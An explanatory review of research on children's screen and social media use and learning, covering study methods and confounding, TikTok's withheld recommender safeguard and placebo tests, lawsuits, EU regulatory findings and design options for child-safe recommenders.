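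| | Heavy viewers | Light viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | 20 children, average 110 | 80 children, average 110 |
| No bedtime stories | 80 children, average 90 | 20 children, average 90 |
| All children | Average 94 | Average 106 |

Heavy viewers score 12 points lower overall, entirely because of confounding. The gap disappears if the researcher adjusts for type of home, which means comparing only children from the same type of home. But researchers can adjust only for what they have measured. If this researcher had measured family income instead of type of home, and income correctly predicted the type of home four times out of five, the adjusted gap would still be about 9 points.

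Parents' education can confound studies of early smartphone ownership and school performance. Italian children whose parents have less education get their first smartphone earlier, according to the University of Milano-Bicocca, and parents' education also predicts how well children do at school.

Reverse causation, in which weak readers turn to videos, is a separate problem. Measuring a child's viewing a year before a reading test doesn't rule this out, because the child may already have been behind, so the better studies also adjust for an earlier test score. Selection can also limit the findings. Families who fill in questionnaires year after year tend to be better off than those who drop out, so their results may not apply to the families who left.

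### School tests in Ontario

Li, Keown-Stoneman and colleagues (2025), in *Screen Time and Standardized Academic Achievement Tests in Elementary School*, matched parents' reports of their children's screen time with the children's results on Ontario's provincial tests. The study included grade 3 results for 3,322 children and grade 6 results for 2,084. Parents estimated daily time on television, DVDs, computers, video games and handheld devices when the children were, on average, five and a half, about three years before the grade 3 test.

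The tests place each child below, at or above the provincial standard. Each extra daily hour of screen time was associated with 9% lower odds of reaching a higher level in grade 3 reading (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 0.96). The odds were also 9% lower for grade 3 mathematics and 10% lower for grade 6 mathematics.

In grade 3, 31% of the children were above the standard in reading and 13% were below it. An odds ratio of 0.91, a 9% reduction in odds, would change those shares only to about 29% and 14%. For grade 6 reading, the estimate was 0.97 (confidence interval 0.90 to 1.05), which Li and colleagues could not distinguish from no association. That interval also includes the grade 3 estimate, so these results do not show that the association weakens with age.

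Li and colleagues adjusted for family income, the mother's education, ethnicity, whether the child lived with both parents, and whether the child had a special education plan at school, among other things. They did not adjust for early reading ability or for how much anyone read to the child, so differences in either could explain part of the result. About half of the families earned more than 150,000 Canadian dollars a year, and nine in ten mothers had been to college or university. The earliest screen data date from 2008, when few five-year-olds had a feed of any kind.

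### One American cohort, several papers

Much of the recent news about social media and children's minds comes from one project, the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study. It recruited nearly 12,000 American children aged about 9 or 10 between 2016 and 2018 and has tested them repeatedly since. When several ABCD papers agree, they are not independent confirmations, because they draw on the same children.

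In October 2025, the paediatrician Jason Nagata and colleagues published a research letter in JAMA on 6,554 of these children, grouped by how their social media use changed over two years. About 58% used almost none throughout, 37% were using it for roughly an hour a day by age 13, and 6% for about three hours. HealthDay (2025) gives the differences in test scores between each group of users and the children who used almost none. *Associations of adolescent social media use trajectories with spatial and verbal memory* (Nagata, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is a similar analysis of 7,528 children from the cohort, using different tests. In one of them, the child hears a list of 15 words five times and recalls as many as possible each time.

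| Test | About an hour a day | About three hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Reading words aloud (2025) | −1.39 points (0.09 SD) | −1.68 points (0.11 SD) |
| Picture vocabulary (2025) | −2.09 points (0.14 SD) | −3.85 points (0.26 SD) |
| Memory for picture sequences (2025) | −2.03 points (0.14 SD) | −4.51 points (0.30 SD) |
| Word list, total of five attempts (2026) | −1.38 words (0.15 SD) | −1.90 words (0.21 SD) |
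| Word list after half an hour (2026) | −0.41 words (0.14 SD) | −0.55 words (0.19 SD) |

The conversions for 2025 assume a standard deviation of 15 points, which is usual for these tests. If the children in the sample varied less than that, the effects were somewhat larger. In the 2026 analysis, the average child recalled 44 out of a possible 75 words over five attempts, and the heaviest users recalled about two fewer words than similar children.

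Both analyses adjusted for family background and other screen use, and the 2026 paper also adjusted for each child's score on the same test two years earlier. That adjustment accounts for children who were already behind at the start, but not for those who fell behind during the two years and turned to their phones as they did, because the researchers measured social media use up to the visit when they gave the final test.

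Children who used social media for three hours a day scored only 0.3 points lower in reading than those who used it for about one. If each hour on social media replaced reading or schoolwork, the gap between users and non-users should grow roughly in line with the hours. Since the gap is nearly the same for light and heavy users, it looks more like a difference between the families who allow social media at 11 and those who don't. The gaps in vocabulary and picture memory were about twice as large for heavy users as for light users, which fits better with social media replacing reading or schoolwork.

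The survey's categories are a greater problem for research on recommenders. It asked about social media such as Instagram, Facebook and Twitter, and grouped YouTube with television and video games under other screen use. Nagata and colleagues adjusted for that other use, so time spent on YouTube's recommendations was a control variable, while time spent looking at friends' holiday pictures on social media counted as exposure. The children also estimated their own hours, and such estimates are only moderately accurate. In earlier research that Nagata and colleagues cite, they had a correlation of 0.49 with use recorded by a phone.

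*Associations between social media and crystallized and fluid performance trajectories* (2025, *Journal of Research on Adolescence*) followed the ABCD children for longer, estimating how each child's social media use and test performance changed over four years. Children whose use rose faster progressed more slowly in reading, vocabulary, attention and impulse control, but faster in processing speed.

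The speed result makes it harder to argue that heavy users do worse at everything. However, the researchers caution in the University of Georgia's *Frequent social media use could impact child development* that the benefit may be limited to tests taken on a screen, where practice with a phone could help. They also acknowledge that children who already struggle to concentrate may be drawn to social media. Petrova (2025), in *Higher social media engagement linked to reduced performance on cognitive assessments*, reports that the JAMA letter had found no significant difference in either impulse control or processing speed. Two analyses of the same cohort can evidently differ on attention depending on the period and the statistical model.

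### Are the differences too small to matter?

The psychologist Chris Ferguson dismissed the JAMA results in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to research letter on social media use trajectories*, saying the effects were so small that they were probably "statistical noise". But chance is an unlikely explanation, because in the 2026 paper the confidence interval for light users on the word list runs from −1.82 to −0.94 words, well clear of zero. Confounding is a much better explanation, and a large sample does not reduce it.

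Dan Florell, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, made a milder criticism in *Kids’ Social Media Use Linked to Lower Reading and Memory Scores* (Langreo, 2025). He called the differences subtle and noted that even the heaviest users scored near the average for the tests. Nagata replied that the study covered only two years, that differences could add up over time, and that a few points matter when they affect millions of children. This reply holds if social media causes the gap. If the gap comes from family differences that were already there, there is no reason for it to grow with use, and keeping children off Instagram would not close it.

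In an editorial published with the letter, Sheri Madigan and colleagues argued for introducing age limits and better design standards now, because perfect evidence "will never come". This is reasonable as policy, which often has to be made under uncertainty, but it doesn't make the evidence stronger.

City Journal's *Social Media Hurts Kids’ Brains. Or Maybe Not?* (2026) describes a more useful challenge by Jordan Lasker, a data blogger who writes as Crémieux. After the 2026 paper appeared, he reanalysed the ABCD data by comparing siblings, who share parents and a home, and by comparing children with themselves at different ages. Most of the associations were no longer statistically significant. Two of the comparisons within children still pointed to harm, which Lasker suggests may reflect changes in the family over time.

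Sibling comparisons remove much confounding, including differences in whether children are read bedtime stories. The economist Emily Oster makes this point about another study, of screen time and test scores between ages 9 and 11. She found its sibling analysis, which showed no effect in either direction, the most compelling part. But siblings often have similar habits, so there are fewer differences to compare, and errors in their reported hours matter more. City Journal adds that Lasker's figures are for one hour of use, so they will look smaller than figures comparing three hours with none. His results weaken the case that social media lowers test scores, but they don't show that it has no effect.

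Researchers also study "problematic" use, as in *Problematic social media use trajectories are linked with lower cognitive performance* (Nagata, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Questionnaires on problematic use typically ask whether a child has tried to cut down and failed, or gets upset without the phone. This is different from exposure, since a child may scroll for three hours and still stop when dinner is ready. Difficulty stopping is partly a matter of weak self-control, so we should expect some association with cognitive test scores even if social media has no effect on cognition.

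### Eight minutes a day in Bern

Short videos are more relevant to recommendation systems because a feed usually selects them. *Short-form video consumption in primary school children* examined 376 pupils in Bern, Switzerland, whose parents reported that they watched an average of eight minutes of short video a day. Pupils who watched more did worse in reading and had more problems with attention and learning, according to their parents. They did not do worse in mathematics or on tests of cognitive control, the ability to direct attention and resist impulses. The result for cognitive control is consistent with the laboratory experiment in which ten minutes of Shorts had no clear effect on children's memory for digits.

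An average of eight minutes a day is under an hour a week, which leaves little room for videos to displace reading. A few children may have watched far more than the average, but it seems at least as likely that watching short videos is a marker for something else, such as parental education, since children of less educated parents watched more. The researchers also measured viewing and reading at about the same time, so weak readers may have preferred videos to begin with.

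### Before and after a first account

In *Longitudinal effect of early social media use on standardized learning outcomes*, Gui, Respi and colleagues (2026) made a more serious attempt to separate the effect of early social media use from that of pupils' backgrounds. They asked 5,227 pupils in northern Italy when they had opened their first personal social media account, then linked the answers to the pupils' results in national tests since primary school. They compared pupils who opened an account in grade 6, 7 or 8 with similar pupils who waited until grade 9 or later.

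The method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (later score − earlier score, early group) − (later score − earlier score, late group)

Suppose pupils who open accounts early go from 200 points to 206, while those who wait go from 190 to 200. The early group gained 6 points instead of 10, so the estimated effect of opening an account early is −4 points. Permanent differences between the groups cancel out because they affect a pupil's earlier and later scores equally. The estimate is right only if the two groups would have progressed at the same rate had nobody opened an account, which statisticians call the parallel trends assumption.

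In *Does Early Access to Social Media Harm Later Learning?*, Gui and Abbiati report that pupils who opened an account in grade 6 had followed much the same path as the others up to grade 5. By grade 8, they were about 0.2 standard deviations behind in both Italian and mathematics. By grade 10, the gap was unchanged in Italian and wider in mathematics. For comparison, boys in the sample led girls in grade 8 mathematics by 0.19 standard deviations. Gui and Abbiati put the early account holders' loss at roughly half of what a year of intensive tutoring adds.

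The researchers found no effect on English, which they attribute to how much English Italian teenagers come across online. This is plausible, but pupils take the English test only in grades 5 and 8. With one test before the accounts and one after, nobody can check whether the groups were progressing at the same rate beforehand.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to early social media use*, the statistician Kevin McConway accepts the methods as generally appropriate but is not convinced that they rule out other explanations. Matching can balance the groups only on characteristics that the researchers recorded, and difference-in-differences can't remove the effect of a cause that begins to affect the groups differently at about the time pupils open their accounts. Simon White, another statistician, counts twelve comparisons in the main results and notes that a strict correction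 for so many tests would leave fewer significant. The pupils also had to remember, years later, when they had opened their accounts.

The pandemic could be a cause of this kind. Gui and Abbiati surveyed pupils in grades 10 and 11 in autumn 2023. Most would have finished grade 5 in 2018 or 2019 and grade 8 in 2021 or 2022, so the school closures of 2020 fell between the two tests. Children with less supervision at home may have opened accounts sooner and learned less while schools were shut. Early account holders would then have fallen behind between grades 5 and 8 even if the accounts did no harm.

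Even so, this is better evidence of harm than a simple comparison of heavy and light users. The gap could also understate the harm, because the study left out school dropouts and pupils in vocational training, and it counted children as unexposed until they opened their own account, even if they had already been scrolling on a parent's.

Almost every pupil already had a smartphone when they opened their first account, so the estimate covers phone and account together. Of the possible explanations Gui and Abbiati tested, the strongest was how often pupils used their phones while studying, at meals, during sport or at night. An earlier study, *Earlier smartphone acquisition negatively impacts language proficiency* (Gerosa and Gui, 2023), is consistent with this. It found that getting a phone earlier harmed language scores only among heavy media users. *Precocità digitale e risultati di apprendimento*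 (Ercolanoni, Gui and Respi, 2025), another Italian analysis, linked early access to devices, except personal computers, with lower scores in Italian and mathematics. The exception may arise because computers interrupt children less than phones they carry around, or because families who buy computers for young children differ from those who buy phones.

Gui and Abbiati list algorithmic recommendations, endless scrolling and notifications among the features that regulators should examine. Their data can't separate the effects of these features, and they acknowledge that they can't even distinguish passive viewing from active use. Notifications from a group chat, for example, would interrupt homework just as much as a feed would.

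### Learning from children who watch nothing

Caetano, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Is Video Watching Bad for Kids?*, try to measure the confounding and subtract it. They use a method called bunching, which relies on the fact that no child can watch less than zero minutes of video. The children who watch none are therefore a mixed group. Some would watch with a little encouragement, while others are so uninterested, or have such strict parents, that they would watch none even with a lot of encouragement.

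Watching five minutes of video a day can hardly affect a child's skills. If average scores still jump between children who watch none and children who watch five minutes a day, the jump must come from other differences between the children. Researchers can use the size of this jump to estimate how much confounding there is among all the children.

In an example with invented numbers, scores fall by 3 points for each daily hour among children who watch any video, and the line through their scores reaches 100 at zero hours. Children who watch none average 101, and their inclination to watch is assumed to be equivalent, on average, to minus half an hour. That half hour of inclination accounts for the 1-point difference, so a full hour accounts for 2 points. Of the 3 points lost per hour, 2 therefore reflect the kind of child who watches more, and 1 is an effect of the video.

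The weak point is the figure of minus half an hour, which researchers cannot observe and have to infer from the spread of viewing times among the other children. They also have to assume that inclination to watch is related to skills in the same way below zero as above it.

Caetano and colleagues use this approach on school-aged children in the United States and estimate that an extra hour of video a day harms social and emotional skills, increasing inward problems, such as depression, and outward ones, such as difficulty getting along with others. The estimated effect on mathematics is positive, but the effect on cognitive skills as a whole is smaller and not statistically significant. For Hispanic children, they find benefits to both cognitive skills and social and emotional skills, which may be because video helps some of them get to know American culture. Each additional hour has about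 the same effect whether a child watches a little or a lot.

The mathematics result contradicts the Ontario result, where more screen time was associated with lower scores. The studies may differ in the children, the measures of viewing or the adjustment for other factors, and any of these could explain the contradiction. At the least, it shows that the choice of method can change whether the estimated effect is positive or negative, not just its size. Caetano and colleagues estimate the effect of watching videos in general, so their results apply to recommended videos only if those affect children in much the same way as other videos.

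### Toddlers, talk and shared viewing

Most of the research on screen use in children under five is about language. Alghadier, Elnaggar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Screen Time*, reviewed 27 studies, 17 of them mainly about language. In the largest study, Rayce and colleagues (2024) surveyed the parents of 31,125 Danish two- and three-year-olds. Children who used a mobile device for an hour or more a day had poorer language scores. The sample is so large that chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but parents reported screen use and language at the same time, so the survey can't show which came first.

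Gath and colleagues (2026) followed 6,281 children in New Zealand from age 2 to age 8. Those with more early screen exposure later had smaller vocabularies, weaker writing and number skills, and more trouble with other children. Adjusting for social background reduced these associations but did not remove them. As in the bedtime-story example, the remaining associations could be due to some harm from screens or to incomplete measures of background.

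The most informative study of how screens might affect language is much smaller. Brushe and colleagues (2024) had 220 Australian children wear recorders that captured 16 hours of sound at a time, which avoids relying on parents' memories. With more screen time, children heard fewer words from adults, made fewer sounds themselves and took part in fewer exchanges, and the differences were largest at age three. Toddlers learn to talk largely through such exchanges, so screens could plausibly slow language development by reducing them. But a parent who turns on a video in order to cook might not have talked much during that time anyway, in which case the screen did not cause all of the reduction in talk.

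Parents' reasons for using video may also matter. In a study by the psychologist Sarah Kucker and colleagues, described by Medical Xpress (2024), children aged 17 to 30 months watched videos for nearly two hours a day, and those who watched more had smaller vocabularies. Children whose parents used videos to calm or occupy them tended to speak in shorter phrases. The videos could be the cause, but a toddler who can't yet say what is wrong probably also needs calming more often.

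Alghadier and colleagues conclude that content, context and parents' behaviour consistently change the association between screens and development. Watching with a child seems to help, particularly if the adult talks about what is on the screen, asks questions and connects it to the child's own life. Sitting silently beside the child may do little. Alghadier and colleagues did not grade the quality of the studies, and some are weak. In one study of 60 Indian children aged 1 to 4, those who watched more, within recommended limits, communicated better. Age may explain this, because older children both talk better and watch more.

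Parents who discuss a programme with a two-year-old probably also talk to the child more at other times, so a randomised trial of shared viewing would be better evidence than any of these comparisons. The findings are still a reason to consider more than hours of screen use. If content matters, a recommender could help or harm children through what it selects. The study of American toddlers' YouTube histories examined content and found no significant association between it and the children's executive function.

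### Does viewing replace reading?

The most common explanation for lower reading scores among children who use screens more is displacement, meaning that they spend less time on books and so get less practice. Poulain, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) checked this directly in *Performance on an attention test is positively related to reading* by asking the parents of 1,057 children in Leipzig, Germany, about the children's screen use and reading.

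Among the 617 children aged 6½ to 11, the correlation between time spent watching films and television and time spent reading for pleasure was only −0.07, which was not statistically significant. Given how much the children varied in both activities, this corresponds to about three minutes less reading for each extra hour of viewing a day. Among the younger children, an extra hour of viewing went with about five minutes less of being read to.

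These figures are well below what they would be if children simply swapped books for screens. Parents' estimates are rough, which weakens any correlation, and some families may have more free time for both reading and screens. The figures also cover films and television rather than feeds, which a child can open in a spare ten minutes that might have gone to a comic. Still, most of the extra viewing in Leipzig must have replaced something other than books.

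Displacement of reading may matter more at younger ages. A study of 84 New Zealand children aged 3 to 5, included in the review by Alghadier and colleagues, found that reduced shared reading statistically accounted for the association between screen time and language. In the Danish survey, frequent reading partly offset the association between mobile use and poorer comprehension, but not the association between mobile use and speech.

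Poulain and colleagues also gave the children an attention test that required pressing a key whenever a fish appeared (for the older children, only if it followed a plane). Older children who watched more missed more fish, and those who read more made fewer mistakes overall. Exciting videos may make quieter tasks harder to bear, or restless children may be drawn to videos because the reward is quick. Poulain and colleagues cite an earlier study that followed children over time and found evidence of influence in both directions.

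### The fall in reading and its timing

In their introduction to Gui and Abbiati's article, the social psychologist Jon Haidt and Zach Rausch link phone-based childhoods to falling test scores in many countries. Enjoyment of reading has also fallen, although it recovered slightly in Britain in 2026.

Social media could have a large enough effect to explain a national decline in scores. If opening an account early does lower a pupil's score by 0.2 standard deviations, and half of a country's pupils do so, the country's average would fall by 0.1 standard deviations. That is about 10 points on the scale used by PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, and would be clearly visible in a country's results.

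An effect large enough to explain the decline is still only a possible cause, however. Smartphones, messaging, online games and short video all spread among children within about a decade, and then the pandemic closed schools. Ontario held no provincial tests in 2020 or 2021. We can't tell from a single downward trend how much each of these changes contributed, and even if phones were responsible for most of it, recommendations are only one of the things children use phones for. Britain's small recovery is no easier to interpret. Children had not given up their feeds, so something else must also affect how many enjoy reading.

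Comparing places that adopted recommended feeds at different times would be more informative than looking at one national trend. If a platform had replaced a feed of friends' posts with a recommended one in some regions a year before others, researchers could compare how children's reading changed in the two groups of regions, much as Gui's team compared pupils who opened accounts early and late. Phones, games and school closures would be roughly the same in both groups, and only the type of feed would differ.

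## Company records and official investigations

A platform can randomly assign some accounts to a new version of its recommender, keep others on the old one, and compare what the two groups do. This experiment, called an A/B test, is a better comparison than one between two regions that adopted a feed at different times. In a variant that TikTok calls a backtest, most users have already received the change and a randomly chosen minority go without it.

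Any difference between the groups beyond chance comes from the recommender, and the groups can be very large. The laboratory experiment on YouTube Shorts could reliably detect only differences of about 0.42 standard deviations or more. A test that compares 15 million accounts with 135 million could detect a difference of less than 0.001 standard deviations. Even if only one account in a hundred belonged to a child, the test could detect a difference among children of less than 0.01 standard deviations.

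Outsiders cannot run such tests and seldom see the results. After a hearing in 2021, two US senators asked TikTok for its research on teenagers' mental health. According to a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026), the company sent third-party reports that were already public and screenshots of its own website. The European Commission has also investigated whether TikTok gives researchers proper access to public data, and issued preliminary findings in October 2025, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. But researchers could not tell from public data which accounts were in which test group. Most of what the public knows about TikTok's internal tests has come from lawsuits and journalists.

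### The safeguard TikTok withheld

In December 2021, TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos that could do harm when watched repeatedly, such as videos about loneliness or extreme dieting. It did not announce that a tenth of its American users would go without this protection. Bloomberg Businessweek reported this in August 2026, based on a confidential document that TikTok wrote in March 2023 and later handed over in litigation. A court has sealed the document, so the public knows it only through reporting, mainly by Olivia Carville. She summarises it in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026), and The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”* gives further details.

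| Question | What is public |
|---|---|
| What did TikTok withhold? | Changes to the recommender meant to break up runs of similar, potentially harmful videos |
| From whom? | 10% of US users, about 15 million people, including an unknown number of minors |
| For how long? | Up to a year |
| What did it measure? | Daily active users and other "core metrics", without a full list |
| What did it find? | Nothing published |

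Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to TikTok on 19 August. Their letter relies on the Bloomberg report for its account of the test, so it isn't independent confirmation. Its 13 questions are a useful list of the missing information, including the dates, the number of minors of each age in each group, every metric used, and any difference between the groups in exposure to harmful content. The senators set a deadline of 1 September. News 12's *Sen. Blumenthal demands answers from TikTok over allegations it disabled safeguards* (2026) reports that Blumenthal was still demanding answers the next day.

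The published accounts differ on whether the control group had the safeguard before the experiment. Carville writes that TikTok switched it off for this group, while The Next Web writes that TikTok kept the group on the old version. If these users had the safeguard and then lost it, their feeds before and after the change would provide a second comparison.

TikTok says the test was routine and that it has since refined its testing. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) quotes a court filing in which TikTok confirmed running tests where some users "continued to receive the original experience", but denied that this made the platform less safe for them. If the safeguard worked, that denial is hard to reconcile with the safeguard's purpose.

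The senators accept that testing for effectiveness is common practice, but they object to the inclusion of minors and to the apparent interest in "stickiness", or how well the app keeps its users. The document describes the decision as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact on DAU", meaning daily active users. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* asks whether TikTok would have withdrawn the safeguard if the safeguard had reduced use. It also gives the best counterargument, that usage figures are only one consideration in changing a recommender and that users with the safeguard probably still saw some depressing videos.

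Commercial measures would be weak evidence about harm, even with perfect randomisation. If people with the safeguard used TikTok for 94 minutes a day and people without it for 95, that would be good evidence that the safeguard changed behaviour, but not that teenagers felt better. People may leave a feed sooner because they feel less compelled to keep watching or because it has become duller. A short questionnaire about mood, sent to a random sample of both groups, would have been more informative and inexpensive.

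A former leader of a TikTok trust and safety team told Bloomberg that the control group was too large and that the test should have excluded minors and content such as suicide videos. TikTok's own review recommended a control group of under 1% and a test of seven days. A 1% group would still have contained at least 1.8 million people, enough to detect an average difference of about 0.002 standard deviations. But a seven-day test cannot measure how months of repetitive videos affect a 14-year-old. Measuring slow harm this way requires leaving some users exposed to it, which is a strong reason to keep children out of the control group even if researchers learn less.

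### A death in the control group

TikTok compiled the document after Businessweek asked about teenagers' safety. In it, the company reviewed the account of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York State who was in the test's control group from 25 January 2022 and died by suicide the following month. TikTok's reviewers examined the 7,563 videos he had watched in his last two weeks, an average of 540 a day. They found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles but did not break TikTok's rules, and that almost 10% broke them. According to the document, the company's strategies against filter bubbles, or repetitive feeds, "did not take effect on this user by design".

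These figures are strong evidence of what one boy watched, but they do not show that the safeguard would have prevented his death. Nobody outside TikTok knows how different his feed would have been with it. The safeguard targeted videos that are harmful mainly when repeated, whereas the 700 or so that broke the rules should not have been on the platform at all. Suicide rarely has a single cause. A teenager may linger on sad videos because he is already unhappy, and a feed that then shows him hundreds more could make him worse without having started the problem.

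The control group could have helped answer the more general question. TikTok offers mental health resources to users who search for suicide content, so it can evidently detect such searches. If teenagers without the safeguard made more of these searches than teenagers with it, that would be much better evidence of harm than any single user's history, although it could not explain an individual death.

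In May 2023, two months after the review, TikTok told Congress in written answers that it did not believe use of the platform had caused any suicides. The Next Web reports that TikTok did not mention the backtest in those answers. Chase's parents sued TikTok for wrongful death. A judge dismissed the case in 2025 under Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from liability for much of what their users post. An appeal is pending.

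### A button that did nothing

New York State alleges that TikTok also ran placebo tests. Its lawsuit, first filed in 2024 and based largely on consumer protection law, accuses the company of designing an addictive service and misleading the public about safety (*People v. TikTok Inc*, New York Supreme Court, 2026). In October 2026, a judge ordered new parts of the complaint unsealed. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Jones, 2026) reports that they concern tools such as Algo Refresh, which is supposed to reset a user's recommendations.

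According to the complaint, TikTok repeatedly gave thousands of people who chose these tools, including children and teenagers, a version that did nothing. They believed they had reset their feeds. TikTok then compared time on the site and advertising revenue between this group and people who got the working version.

A placebo group is a sound way to isolate the effect of the new recommendations, because people who press a reset button may already have decided to use the app less, and pressing it may itself reassure them. But these users had asked for a different feed, some presumably to get away from videos that upset them, and TikTok let them think they had received one. A product manager for digital wellbeing objected internally that the feature was about transparency and control, and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that".

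TikTok broadly denies New York's allegations and says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features. The state also alleges that even the working version of Algo Refresh changed recommendations only temporarily. European officials later reached a similar conclusion about refreshing the feed, which makes this part of the complaint more credible. The published accounts do not give the size of the difference between the working and placebo groups, which would show how much a reset feed changes behaviour.

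Lawyers chose the messages that appear in a complaint to help win the case, and TikTok has tried to keep many documents in the state cases sealed. Neither side has much reason to publish a dull result, such as a test in which a new ranking made no difference, so the public sees a skewed sample of the company's experiments. Earlier disclosures have the same problem. In 2024, reporters obtained documents from a lawsuit by Kentucky. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Senators call on TikTok to produce documents in response to NPR report* (2024) describes how senators then requested all related material. The senators now say the documents showed that executives knew certain safety tools were ineffective but valued them as talking points. If so, that is evidence of what executives believed, but checking whether they were right would still require the underlying data.

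Much of the internal material about children also has little to do with recommendation. For example, *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz Lead Letter Demanding Answers From Meta* (2026), from Senator Britt's office, concerns a delay in making young users' accounts private by default. That setting may affect which strangers can contact a child, but it does not rank videos.

### What juries and settlements decide

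In March 2026, a California jury found YouTube and Instagram negligent for aiming addictive features at children and awarded one plaintiff $6 million, The Next Web reports. The case concerned a woman's addiction to social media, according to Axios' *TikTok pressed by senators over experiment that withheld safety measures* (2026). Of the outcomes below, this is the only one that included a ruling on whether a platform's design had harmed a young user.

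| Case | Outcome | Ruling on harm? |
|---|---|---|
| California plaintiff against YouTube and Meta | Negligent; $6 million | Yes, for one person |
| The same trial, TikTok and Snap | Settled before it began | No |
| Chase Nasca's parents against TikTok | Dismissed; appeal pending | No |
| Alabama against TikTok | Settled for up to $300 million and changes for teenagers | No |
| Nearly every US state against Meta | Settled for up to $18 billion and changes to its platforms | No |
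| New York against TikTok | Pending | Not yet |

A civil jury decides whether a company's conduct more likely than not harmed a particular person, based on the evidence the two opposing sides present. Researchers usually estimate an average effect across many people and try to account for other explanations. Both answers can be right even when they differ, because a design might seriously harm one girl and make no measurable difference to the average child. The verdict also covered a group of addictive features, so it cannot show how much of the woman's addiction came from recommendations and how much from other features, such as autoplay or notifications.

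Settlements are even weaker evidence. A company may pay because it expects to lose, because a trial would expose more documents, or because the alternative is thousands of separate cases. Under Meta's agreement, $5.3 billion of its payment over ten years depends on whether TikTok and Snap commit to similar changes and contributions. The sum is the result of a negotiation between companies and states, and nobody can use it to estimate an effect on children's sleep or reading.

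### The European case against the For You feed

The European Commission's case against TikTok is about the recommender itself. On 6 November 2026, the Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that TikTok had probably broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their recommenders create and to take effective measures against them. The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok did neither adequately for the "rabbit hole effect", in which somebody who watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image gets more and more of them.

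The European Commission's earlier *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 2026) treated the recommender as one of several addictive features, along with infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. It faulted TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spend on the app at night. The Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time and to adapt the recommender. TikTok told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless".

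*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) gives the fullest account of the evidence behind the November case. Officials said they had obtained TikTok's internal documents and data. They also studied roughly 20,000 videos, with advice from psychiatrists, psychologists and specialists in how recommendation systems are designed. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day", because they believed the harm came from repetition. Labelling videos one at a time, as campaigners do when they count posts that break a platform's rules, cannot detect this kind of harm. Most of the sad videos in Chase Nasca's history were also permitted.

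The officials were probably right that they did not need TikTok's exact algorithm to assess exposure, since a feed's contents show whether it is repetitive. They described expert judgement about how that repetition affects teenagers' mental health, but no comparison of how teenagers fared under different feeds. They also kept their test methods secret so that platforms could not game them, which is sensible for a regulator but prevents researchers from repeating the tests.

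In its risk report for 2025, TikTok acknowledges that repeated viewing of similar videos, a problem it calls "Concentrated Content", may affect wellbeing even when each video is allowed (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). Its main remedy is "dispersion", which avoids recommending similar videos in a row. TikTok rates the remaining risk as medium, citing among other things how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that dispersion applies to videos TikTok does not remove, so the number of removals cannot show whether dispersion works. TikTok also judges its user controls by how many people adopt them. A backtest like the one from 2022 could have measured how many similar videos people receive with and without dispersion.

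The Commission considers dispersion ineffective. It says that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button may not change the feed enough, because the algorithm gives viewing time priority over the user's stated choice. Independent evidence supports at least the emphasis on viewing time. When researchers used bots to repeat earlier audits in 2025, viewing time had the strongest influence on TikTok's feed.

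The Commission therefore wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time to choose recommendations, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

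A company can breach this duty by failing to assess a serious risk, even without proof that its feed harmed any particular child. According to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), TikTok may now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, a figure that neither TikTok nor its parent company, ByteDance, publishes.

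## Changes to the design of recommenders for children

The European Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos, but a company can change a recommender in many other ways. It can shrink the catalogue, filter or penalise unsuitable items, change how the app displays recommendations, or let people make more of the choices. Researchers have tried few of these changes on children, so much of the evidence comes from stored data, test accounts and adults.

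### A vetted catalogue

If people check every item in advance, a recommender can at worst choose something dull or badly matched. On Freadom, for example, education specialists vet each story before the software ranks it.

Automated checks are less reliable. *Keep It PG or Let It Go?* (De Water, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, gives examples of videos about stock splits, complex numbers, reproduction and death that YouTube Kids offered on its setting for the youngest children. Most would bore a three-year-old more than upset one, but it seems unlikely that anyone had checked whether they suited children that age.

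Checking videos by hand is feasible if the catalogue is small. Somebody who watched for six hours a day could check about 70 five-minute videos daily, or 10,000 in roughly seven months of working days. A child who watches an hour a day would take more than two years to finish them. But the catalogue would not include this week's football or the latest Minecraft update, which older children want. Bored children may leave for the main app, as the auditors of TikTok's mode for under-13s feared.

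### Filtering by age

An audience-label filter, which removes everything rated above the user's age, should run before the final ranking. In the tests on stored anime records, 11 of a typical 16-year-old's 25 recommendations were rated for older viewers. Deleting them after ranking would leave a list of 14, while filtering first would fill all 25 places with permitted titles.

The filter needs a label for each item and an age for each user. Films have age ratings, but most YouTube videos have no comparable label. YouTube asks creators to declare whether a video is made for children, but those who disguise violent cartoons as nursery rhymes are unlikely to answer honestly.

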